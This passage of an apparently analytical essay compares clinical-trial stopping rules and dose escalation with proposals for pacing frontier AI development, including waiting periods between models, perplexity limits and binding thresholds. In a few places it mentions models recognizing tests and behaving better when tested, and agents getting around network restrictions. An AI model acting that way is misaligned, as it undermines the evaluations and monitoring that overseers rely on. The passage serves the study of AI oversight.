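A trial can also become pointless without becoming dangerous. In a trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 outpatients, only three of 558 participants had a clot or similar event. *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* (Ellenberg and Shaw, 2022) cites this as an easy case, because the drugs can cause bleeding and there was almost nothing for them to prevent.

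Most futility decisions depend on conditional power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result at the planned end, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. If a fraction t of the data has arrived, the current test statistic is z, and θ is the final z that the designers would expect if the assumption were true, then conditional power is roughly

Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)),

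where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is what the existing data contribute to the final result, and the second is what the remaining patients should add. Boards commonly consider stopping when conditional power is below 10% to 20%.

Ellenberg and Shaw imagine a trial designed to detect an improvement in survival from 25% on drug A to 50% on drug B, with 90% power. That power makes θ about 3.24. Halfway through, 10 of 40 patients on A and 8 of 38 on B have survived, so z is about −0.42. If the remaining patients do as well on B as the designers hoped, the formula gives a conditional power of about 19%, close to Ellenberg and Shaw's figure of 17%. They also calculate how conditional power changes with the timing of the interim analysis and the assumption about the remaining patients, given a similar trend in the data so far.

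| Assumed survival in the remaining patients (A vs B) | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% vs 50%, as designed | 63% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 25% vs 60%, better than hoped | 91% | 45% | 5% |
| 25% vs 25%, no difference | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Stopping for futility never makes a useless drug look effective, but it raises the chance of missing a drug that works. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped for futility when its conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis found a significant benefit. The interim analysis had used the investigators' judgments of whether tumors had grown, while the final analysis used those of a central committee.

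A board may also continue a trial that has little chance of success. In a trial of the heart failure drug vesnarinone, more patients were dying on the drug, and the chance of finding the hoped-for benefit had fallen below 2.5%. The board let the trial continue because the trend had not crossed the harm boundary and patients on the drug reported a better quality of life. The final results showed that vesnarinone increased deaths. In the WHI, it was clear long before 2002 that the hormones were not protecting the heart. But millions of women were taking them, and Ellenberg and Shaw argue that an early finding of little or no effect might not have persuaded doctors to change what they prescribed.

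### The aducanumab dispute

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients. The trials compared a low and a high dose with a placebo. The endpoint was decline over 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Under the plan, the program counted as futile if conditional power was below 20% in both trials.

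In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials because an analysis of data up to December 2018 had met this condition. The calculation assumed that future patients in either trial would respond like the average patient across the two. ENGAGE was going badly, so pooling the trials lowered the forecast for EMERGE.

Seven months later, Biogen announced that the data collected up to the stop gave a different result. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo (p = 0.01), but in ENGAGE they had declined 2% more. Biogen's explanation was that a mid-trial change had let more patients receive the full high dose, and that EMERGE had more of these patients because it had enrolled later. That may be right, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results. Ten of FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the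 eleventh was uncertain. FDA still approved aducanumab in 2021, judging that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

Stopping the trials made the dispute harder to settle, because more than a third of the patients had no chance to complete 18 months. If the plan had required calculating conditional power for each trial separately, EMERGE might have continued and settled the dispute.

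### A rule for unequal losses

The WHI designers chose 5% for benefit and 10% for harm by judgment. A simple calculation can connect a stopping threshold to the size of the losses on each side. Let p be the probability that a project is harmful, L_C the loss from continuing a harmful project, and L_S the loss from stopping a safe one. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L_C, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_S. Stopping is better when

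p × L_C > (1 − p) × L_S, which means p > L_S / (L_S + L_C).

If continuing a harmful project is as bad as stopping a safe one, the threshold for stopping is a 50% probability of harm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. This probability, p, is based on all the evidence and is not a p-value. Someone who initially puts it at 0.1% would reach the 1% threshold after a warning sign about ten times as likely in a harmful project as in a safe one. An initial estimate of 2% is already above the threshold, so the project would not begin.

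With a threshold this low, most stops will halt safe projects. If a developer halted 100 projects that each had a 1% chance of being harmful, about 99 would have been safe. The policy could still be right, but it would be hard to defend to investors or the public after a few dozen apparent false alarms.

L_S includes the benefits that people lose by waiting, such as earlier treatments for disease. Suppose a developer is considering a one-year pause, and people disagree about how many deaths the delay would cause and how many a catastrophe would cause. The figures below are invented.

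| Lives lost through delayed benefits | Catastrophe kills 10 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Stop above 1% | Stop above 0.001% |
| 5 million | Stop above 33% | Stop above 0.06% |

Two people who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to stop, because their thresholds could be more than 20,000 times apart. If someone also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, L_C grows so large that almost any nonzero probability would be enough to require a halt. A critic can fairly object that such a rule would forbid nearly everything. Delay might also cause very long-run harms, and nobody has a reliable way to compare them with the losses from extinction.

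Competition also changes the size of the losses. If a rival would train a similar model anyway, stopping might prevent only a tenth of the expected harm, and at a ratio of 1 to 99 the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. But the rival would presumably deliver many of the same benefits too, so stopping would also forfeit less. If both losses shrink to a tenth, the threshold returns to 1%. A developer that uses competition as a reason to continue should account for its effect on both the harm prevented and the benefits lost.

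The rule also leaves out the option of collecting more evidence before deciding, and it treats harm as all or nothing. It would still help if a developer published its L_S and L_C, or at least their ratio, because critics could then see whether they disagree with the developer about the probability or the stakes. To find the ratio, outsiders could adapt the WHI exercise by giving decision-makers a set of invented evaluation results and asking which ones would make them stop.

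### What a clean record can rule out

To use any such threshold, someone has to estimate p. A medical trial's board can do this by counting deaths in two arms. The WHI needed about 85,000 woman-years of follow-up to establish an increase of 8 breast cancers per 10,000 women a year, and it had a control arm to show how many cancers to expect anyway. AI developers have no control arm, and for the worst harms they have no events to count.

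If a model fails dangerously in a fraction r of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a dangerous failure, a developer still can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would have about 3,000 dangerous failures daily.

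| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The calculation is optimistic. If the 1,000 runs are variations on ten scenarios, they may be little more informative than ten independent runs, for which the limit is 26%. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, even a million clean runs would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A catastrophe might also require conditions that no test reproduces, such as many copies of a model working together for weeks.

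Developers can gather evidence faster by counting less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent getting around network restrictions. A board could set a boundary on the number of these incidents per thousand runs. But the count also depends on how closely the developer monitors the runs. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues similarly warn in *Decisions About Early Termination* that when trial staff have more contact with one arm, a higher rate of reported side effects may only reflect more reporting. A developer that improved its monitoring could cross the boundary without its models becoming more dangerous, so the boundary would need to specify the monitoring as well as the count.

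Conditional power is also useful here before testing begins. If developers are concerned about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a study of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. The study may be worth doing for other reasons, but finding no failures should barely change anyone's estimate of that risk.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Before selling a drug, its sponsor has to show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In AI, development and release usually continue unless someone shows that they are too dangerous. The difference matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose people would tolerate one serious failure in 10,000 runs, and a new model has completed 1,000 runs without any. A rule like the one for drugs would block the model's release, because the developer hasn't shown that the failure rate is low enough. Under the usual rule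 for AI, the developer could release it, because nobody has shown that the rate is too high.

A trial in progress is closer to AI development, since it also continues by default until a result crosses a boundary. But AI development has no end point comparable to a trial's. Continuing by default is tolerable in medicine because the trial ends, few people take the drug before then, and a regulator with the legal power to refuse approval reviews everything afterwards.

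Medicine doesn't always keep the burden of proof on a treatment's supporters, either. Regulators had approved hormones after small trials showed that they relieved menopausal symptoms, and doctors then prescribed them to protect the heart, a use no large trial had tested. By the time of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), anyone who thought women should stop taking hormones effectively had to prove it, which took a trial of more than 16,000 women.

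Some developers have voluntarily accepted part of the burden of proof, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra before confirming that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. The loss rule is one way to decide when this should be the default. If the probability of harm is above L_S / (L_S + L_C) before anyone has tested the model, the developer should have to produce evidence of safety before continuing, and if it is below, critics should have to produce evidence of danger. People who disagree about the losses will disagree about which case applies, so choosing a default requires a judgment about how large the losses are.

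## Raising the dose in steps as a model for scaling up AI

Large trials continue unless a result crosses a stopping boundary. By contrast, in Phase I trials, which are usually a drug's first in humans, nobody receives a higher dose until a few people have taken the current one and the investigators have judged the results acceptable.

Many phase I trials recruit healthy volunteers and give a few of them a placebo. Cancer drugs are often too toxic to give to healthy people, so their phase I trials enroll patients, often those who have run out of standard treatments. These trials usually have no control group, because they test how much of the drug people can take rather than whether it works better than something else. The first dose is well below the one that harmed animals. Later doses go up in steps that typically shrink, from a doubling at first to an increase of about a third.

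The aim of the trial is to find the maximum tolerated dose. Before it starts, the investigators decide which side effects are serious enough to count against a dose, such as severe liver damage. These are called dose-limiting toxicities. The investigators also set a window for observing them, often the first three or four weeks of treatment.

### The 3+3 rule

The traditional design for cancer drugs is the 3+3 rule. Investigators give three patients the same dose and wait until the observation window ends.

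- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one has, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up if none of the new three has a dose-limiting toxicity, and otherwise escalation stops.
- If two or three of the first three have one, escalation stops.

The investigators then go back to the next lower dose. If only three patients have taken it, they treat three more. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest one at which at most one of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity.

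Doctors can apply this rule without a computer, but the groups are very small. Suppose a dose causes serious toxicity in 30% of patients. The chance that none of the first three patients has it is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1%, and there is then a 34.3% chance that none of the next three does, which adds 15.1 percentage points. The trial therefore moves past this dose about 49% of the time.

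| True rate of serious toxicity | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

If the investigators raise the dose by mistake, they get another chance to stop, since the next dose is probably more toxic. But at least three more people will have taken it by then. The rule can also stop a trial too early. Oncologists might accept a 20% toxicity rate for a promising cancer drug, but the trial would stop at a dose with that rate 29% of the time, and later patients would get a weaker dose than they could have tolerated.

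### The continual reassessment method

John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, a model-based alternative, in 1990. The investigators choose a target rate of toxicity, say 25%, and a family of curves that relate dose to risk. After each patient or small group, they use Bayesian methods to update the curve with the results from every dose so far. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

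In this invented example, the investigators start with three equally likely possibilities. None of the three patients at dose 1 or the three at dose 2 has serious toxicity, but one of the three at dose 3 does.

| Possibility | Risk at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Probability after nine patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More toxic than predicted | 22% | 32% | 45% | 55% | 15% |
| As predicted | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 59% |
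| Less toxic than predicted | 0.3% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 26% |

Weighting the risks by these probabilities gives about 20% for dose 3 and 28% for dose 4. Dose 4 is closer to 25%, so the next patients get that dose. Under the 3+3 rule, three more patients would take dose 3, because the rule doesn't use the results from the six patients who did well on lower doses.

In simulations, the continual reassessment method usually finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule. Early critics worried that it could raise doses too fast, so later versions start at the lowest dose and don't allow dose levels to be skipped. In 2000, Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell adapted it for side effects that appear slowly. In their version, a patient who is halfway through the observation period without such a side effect counts as about half an observation. Doctors were slow to adopt these model-based designs. André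 Rogatko and colleagues surveyed 1,235 phase I cancer trials in 2007 and found that only 20 had used one.

### Six volunteers in one morning

Neither method helps if everyone takes the drug before the first person has had time to react. On March 13, 2006, a research company tested TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London for TeGenero, the drug's German developer. The drug was an antibody that activates T cells, a type of immune cell, and TeGenero hoped it would treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. The starting dose per kilogram of body weight was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

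Eight healthy men took part, six on the drug and two on placebo. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all eight had received one in little more than an hour, about as long as the first symptoms took to appear. The six on the drug developed headaches, fever and falling blood pressure as their immune cells released large amounts of inflammatory proteins. Within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

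If the staff had waited a few hours after the first infusion, they could have spared five of the six. Later that year, a group of experts led by Gordon Duff advised the British government that a new high-risk drug should be given to one person first, and that person observed before the next is dosed. The group also wanted sponsors to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying only on what animals had tolerated. The European Medicines Agency included both ideas in its 2007 guideline, which sets no standard waiting time because the right interval depends on how fast the drug acts.

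A later disaster exposed a gap in these precautions. In Rennes, France, 84 volunteers had taken BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, in single doses of up to 100 mg or repeated daily doses of up to 20 mg. None had a severe reaction. In January 2016 the next group began taking 50 mg a day, and on the fifth day one man fell ill and went to hospital. The other five took their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and some of the others suffered brain damage. A single dose twice as large had seemed safe, so watching people for a day after one dose could not have revealed the danger. In 2017 the agency revised its guideline to give more attention to repeated dosing and explicit stopping rules.

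### A waiting period between models

A developer that trains a series of models, each with more computing power than the last, is in a similar position to an investigator raising a dose. Each step goes beyond previous experience, and the developer can learn from one step before taking the next only if it leaves time to examine the results. A developer that puts a new model to work on its successor the day training ends repeats the mistake made at Northwick Park, because the model may have written code and selected data for its successor before anyone notices a flaw.

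The AI version could be worse in one respect, because a flawed model that helps build its successor could pass the flaw on. In a drug trial, a bad reaction in one group of patients doesn't change the drug that the next group takes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. The limits are meant to prevent its full form, in which models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Developers would have to wait before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

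Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the period starts when training finishes and applies to models that advance the frontier. It is meant to give human researchers time to examine the new model. If Anthropic has found the model safe to use internally, staff may use it for security and safety research during the 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the trial is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, though he says Anthropic may extend it. (Anthropic also delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, which is a separate measure.)

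Several forecasters have estimated how much extra time such a wait would give. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

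| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | Not reported |

The estimates share a model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. The estimated delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that model doubles the pace of research and the new one would triple it. In 60 days the developer does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. With the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days. Each wait therefore delays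 the developer by 20 days, not 60, although these delays accumulate over successive generations.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, while Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. The critics seem to be right that the wait does little if its purpose is delay. But a gap of a few hours between the TGN1412 infusions would have spared most of the men while barely delaying the drug's development. An observation period can be worth having even if it hardly delays the next step, as long as the harm can appear in that time.

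The proposed wait is also less strict than a phase I observation window, during which no one may take a higher dose. Amodei's wait restricts one use of a new model, so the developer could still start training a larger one during the wait, with help from older models. Other parts of his proposal cover training and release, and would give the government power to block them.

### Perplexity as a measure of the dose

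Investigators who raise a dose in steps need to know how big each step is. Computing power is an obvious measure for AI, but better methods let developers get more from the same amount. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text it has not seen in training and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

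log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

OpenAI published its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the scores fell. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

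| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further major abilities in the last of these ranges, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behavior better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow. According to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later added that companies should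 demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level. A phase I trial has the same default, since the people who want to raise the dose must first show that it is safe enough.

Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admits. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses gains made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some text is also inherently unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, small improvements could accompany large gains in ability.

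The most serious problem with a perplexity limit is probably that it leaves out later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit would have missed almost all of it, and a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through these methods. He also doubts how much the lower score explains the jump in mathematics, because so much else improved at the same time.

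Other critics doubt that the numbers can be compared or checked. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but it could compare directly only because it used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data. Cutting text into smaller pieces generally makes each piece easier to predict, which lowers the score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead. Infocom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the test data is internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and adds that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or date. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits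 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also doesn't define the safety milestone or name anyone to verify it.

Drug trials often measure the concentration of a drug in the blood as well as the dose, because the same dose can produce different levels in different people. In AI, perplexity is more like the blood level than the dose, which corresponds more closely to computing power. But a blood level helps set a limit only once investigators have seen which levels make people ill. OpenAI has a list of abilities matched to scores after the fact, and Pachocki concedes that the matches were not obvious beforehand.

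### Where the comparison with doses is weak

Dose escalation works best when serious toxicity is visible, appears within the observation period and becomes gradually more common as the dose rises. AI harms may have none of these properties. Criminals may find a dangerous use for a model months after its release, and a fault that a model has introduced into software may stay dormant until someone triggers it. The harm also depends on how the model is used. Unlike a milligram of a drug, which is the same in every clinic, a model can do much more when someone connects it to better tools. A month of restricted internal use may therefore be a poor guide to what millions of customers will do.

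AI abilities may also jump between steps. The continual reassessment method estimates the risk at the next dose from how often lower doses caused serious toxicity, which works only if risk rises along a fairly smooth curve. If the next model has an ability that earlier ones lacked, there is no such curve to extend. OpenAI's experience with mathematics suggests this can happen, because important results began to appear soon after it upgraded to a model with a score of about 0.76.

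Medicine has late and cumulative toxicity too, as the Rennes trial showed, so the difference is partly one of degree. A deeper problem is that a developer tests only one model at each scale, which is like having one patient at each dose. The three patients in a 3+3 group differ in age, genes and general health. A thousand copies of a model share the same weights, so running them is more like watching one patient in a thousand situations. That can reveal situations in which the model fails, but not how often the training method produces a dangerous model. Suppose it does so 30% of the time, and testers always recognize the dangerous ones. Three generations in a row would still be safe 34% of the time, the same as the chance that a 3+3 group shows no toxicity at a dose that harms 30% of patients.

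### What a waiting period must contain

In a phase I trial, investigators can raise the dose only after a set number of days has passed, patients have taken the current dose, and the investigators have reviewed what happened. A waiting period before scaling up an AI system would likewise be worthwhile only if people used or tested the current system during that time and reviewed the results.

The length of the wait should depend on the slowest harm it is supposed to catch. If a developer plans to give a model research tasks that take it three weeks, a 14-day wait would end before the model could finish one. In 90 days, one copy could finish four in a row, which might reveal problems that build up, like those in Rennes. Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If each run takes a week, the 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would require 15,000 copies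 running at once during a 14-day wait, or 2,500 during a 90-day one. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and short supervised tasks, but probably not for a laboratory study that has to recruit people and compare their work with and without the model.

The model must also be in use during the wait, because the developer learns nothing about how it behaves at work if it sits idle for two weeks. Anthropic's exemption for safety work helps by allowing some use. The developer could treat the first few tasks like the first volunteer at a new dose, with narrow permissions and close monitoring, and widen access only after reviewing the results. But the exemption also weakens the wait, because a model that improves the monitoring of training runs or finds bugs in the company's software may speed up the next model too. One remedy would be to keep whatever the new model produces, including code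 and data, out of its successor's training until the wait is over.

The 14-day wait should end with a decision. Before it begins, the developer should list the tests that staff must complete and the results that would extend the wait. Someone with no stake in using the model should then confirm that staff have followed the list. Otherwise the wait could end simply because 14 days have passed, and there would be no agreed response to a troubling result on day 13.

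The law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which could be hard to enforce. A simpler rule would follow phase I trials, where investigators measure each increase from the last dose that patients have finished testing. A developer could similarly add up all the gains since the last model that completed a wait, and start a new wait when the total passes a set amount.

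Perplexity may be more useful for this purpose than as an industry-wide limit, because a developer would compare its own models on the same data with the same tokenizer. This would avoid the problem of comparing companies. The developer would still need a second trigger for gains from later training, such as a set increase in the length of tasks the model can complete.

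## Whether a crossed boundary must be obeyed

A developer can set a boundary in advance and still ignore it when a result crosses it. Clinical trials have the same problem. A trial has to stop when a result crosses a binding boundary, but if the boundary is non-binding, often called a guideline, the monitoring board only has to consider stopping.

Some protocols require a trial to stop when a boundary is crossed, while others leave the decision to the board. *CAMERA2*, the protocol for a trial of antibiotics against drug-resistant staph infections, states that the study "will be stopped early" if the p-value for a difference in deaths is 0.001 or less. In *Bedtime vs Morning Antihypertensive Medications in Frail Older Adults*, investigators asked their board only to "consider" stopping, at a p-value of 0.001 for benefit or 0.05 for harm. According to *Women’s Health Initiative Strong and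 Healthy Pragmatic Physical Activity Intervention Trial*, the board for that trial of exercise in older women used no formal boundaries for heart disease because it thought a definitive answer would be worth more than an early, less clear one.

### What an override does to the false-positive rate

Whether a futility boundary must be obeyed affects the trial's false-positive rate. Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, halfway through, and the sponsor will claim success if the final z is at least 1.96. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of reaching that threshold. The designers then add a futility rule that stops the trial halfway if z is below 1. Some useless drugs below 1 at the halfway point would have reached 1.96 by luck, so stopping those trials lowers the false-positive rate to 2.0%.

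The designers can leave the false positive rate at 2.0%, or lower the final threshold to 1.85, which returns the rate to 2.5% and gives a drug that works a better chance of success. But the lower threshold keeps the rate at 2.5% only if every trial below 1 stops. If the board overrides the rule, a useless drug has a 3.2% chance of success.

| Final threshold (z) | False-positive rate if the board always obeys the futility rule | If it always overrides the rule |
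|---|---|---|
| 1.96, treating the rule as non-binding | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.85, treating the rule as binding | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Overriding a binding futility rule raises the false-positive rate more when the rule stops trials more readily. If the rule stops the trial only when the drug is behind (z below 0), overriding it raises the rate from 2.5% to just 2.53%. Harm boundaries require even worse results, so overriding one barely affects the false-positive rate, and the reason to obey it is the safety of the participants. Continuing past a boundary for benefit doesn't raise the rate either, because the design has already counted that crossing as a possible false positive, but it leaves patients in the control arm without a treatment that probably works.

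### What regulators expect

Under both FDA's 2006 guidance on monitoring boards and its 2024 draft guidance, the board makes recommendations and the sponsor decides how to act on them. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, FDA considers non-binding futility rules appropriate in many trials, but warns that a sponsor who continues a trial after it crosses a binding futility boundary no longer controls the false-positive rate.

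The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft of its guideline E20 for public consultation on June 25, 2025. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) covers trials that change in response to interim data according to a plan made in advance. Early stopping is the simplest such change. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) lists the text as a draft of non-binding recommendations, "not for implementation".

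### Three boards that used their judgment

Clofibrate was one of the treatments in the Coronary Drug Project. At several early looks, fewer men had died on clofibrate than on placebo, and the difference passed the ordinary 5% threshold. The board let the trial continue, and the advantage faded. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives the final five-year death rates as 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo. Doctors now rarely use the drug, because trials have consistently found more deaths on it than on placebo, according to *Should We Use PPAR Agonists to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk?*

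The rule overridden in the clofibrate trial was a poor one, an uncorrected 5% threshold, although people often cite the case as a triumph of judgment over rules. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary, a method developed later, would probably have allowed the trial to continue too.

The CHARM program is a better test, because its board recommended continuing after a result had crossed a proper boundary. CHARM tested candesartan, a blood pressure drug, in about 7,600 patients with heart failure. *Pharmacogenomic study of heart failure and candesartan response from the CHARM programme* describes it as three parallel trials in different groups of patients, run in 26 countries with a median follow-up of just over three years. The reduction in deaths across all three trials crossed the boundary for benefit before the program ended, but the gap later narrowed. By the end, about 23% of patients on candesartan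 had died, compared with 25% on placebo (p = 0.055).

Stopping when the results crossed the boundary would have left doctors with an exaggerated estimate of candesartan's benefit. It would also have cut short the three separate trials, which eventually found that the drug clearly reduced cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions in two groups but not in the third, made up of patients whose hearts still pumped normally. But candesartan probably does save some lives, so some patients on placebo may have died because the board waited. CHARM shows that a board can have good reasons to continue past a boundary for benefit, but it offers much less support for continuing past a boundary for harm.

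The Women's Health Initiative's estrogen-alone trial enrolled 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In late 2003 its board split over whether to stop the trial, although no boundary had been crossed. Some members wanted to stop because of strokes, while others wanted to continue and warn the participants. NIH, the funder, ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early. It reasoned that a higher risk of stroke was unacceptable in healthy volunteers when the hormone wasn't protecting their hearts, and that another year was unlikely to change this.

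Estrogen caused about 12 extra strokes and prevented about 6 hip fractures per 10,000 women a year. The estrogen arm also had fewer breast cancers, though it took longer follow-up to confirm that this wasn't luck. The funder's decision was defensible, but it shows that when an independent board is divided, the decision goes back to the organization paying for the experiment. In AI that would be the developer, so a charter should state in advance what happens if the board splits. If the disagreement is about harm, the safest default is a pause.

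### The case for binding rules

A binding rule protects a decision from the pressure of the moment. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance, "when everyone was calm". An executive deciding during a crisis may be thinking about a delayed product, a rival's launch or the share price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, for example, that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day.

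Investors don't always push for speed, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause. One market reaction is weak evidence, and a better answer to concerns about investor pressure is the practice in clinical trials of leaving the decision to a board whose members gain nothing from continuing. Without such a board, a developer whose own executives interpret the results needs a binding rule more than a trial sponsor does.

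Binding rules are also predictable, so staff, customers and regulators can plan around them. But a developer who knows exactly where the boundary is can train a model to just below it, or avoid the test that would show a crossing. A trial sponsor has less room to do this, because patient deaths occur whether or not the sponsor looks for them.

The third argument is that rivals can check a binding promise more easily than a flexible one. Suppose two developers each promise to stop at a certain capability threshold if the other does. If the promise leaves room for judgment, neither can tell a reasonable override from cheating, and both have a reason to cheat first. But a company that wrote its own binding rule can also rewrite it, so firm wording adds little unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

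### The case for judgment

No list of boundaries can cover every reason to stop a trial. CAMERA2 had a mandatory stopping rule for deaths, but the trial ended early because of kidney damage, which affected 23% of patients on the combination of antibiotics and 6% of those on standard treatment. The board needed judgment to stop a trial that had not crossed its boundary, and a binding rule would not have prevented it from doing so. The example therefore doesn't show that a board should be free to continue after a boundary is crossed.

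Endpoints can also conflict, as strokes and fractures did in the Women's Health Initiative's estrogen-alone trial. Designers can agree beforehand on how to weight them, which was the purpose of the Initiative's global index, but this may not settle the decision. In that trial the index was almost exactly neutral, and the board members still disagreed.

The most serious objection to binding rules in AI is that the thresholds may be wrong. A trial's designers know roughly how many deaths to expect, while a developer may have to write a threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. Obeying a badly set threshold could needlessly delay useful work. The developer could still obey the threshold for the current model, unless an outsider agrees that it was a mistake, and correct it for the next one. This would sometimes waste months, but it would also prevent a developer from avoiding a threshold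 by declaring it badly set after one of its models crossed it.

### If-then commitments

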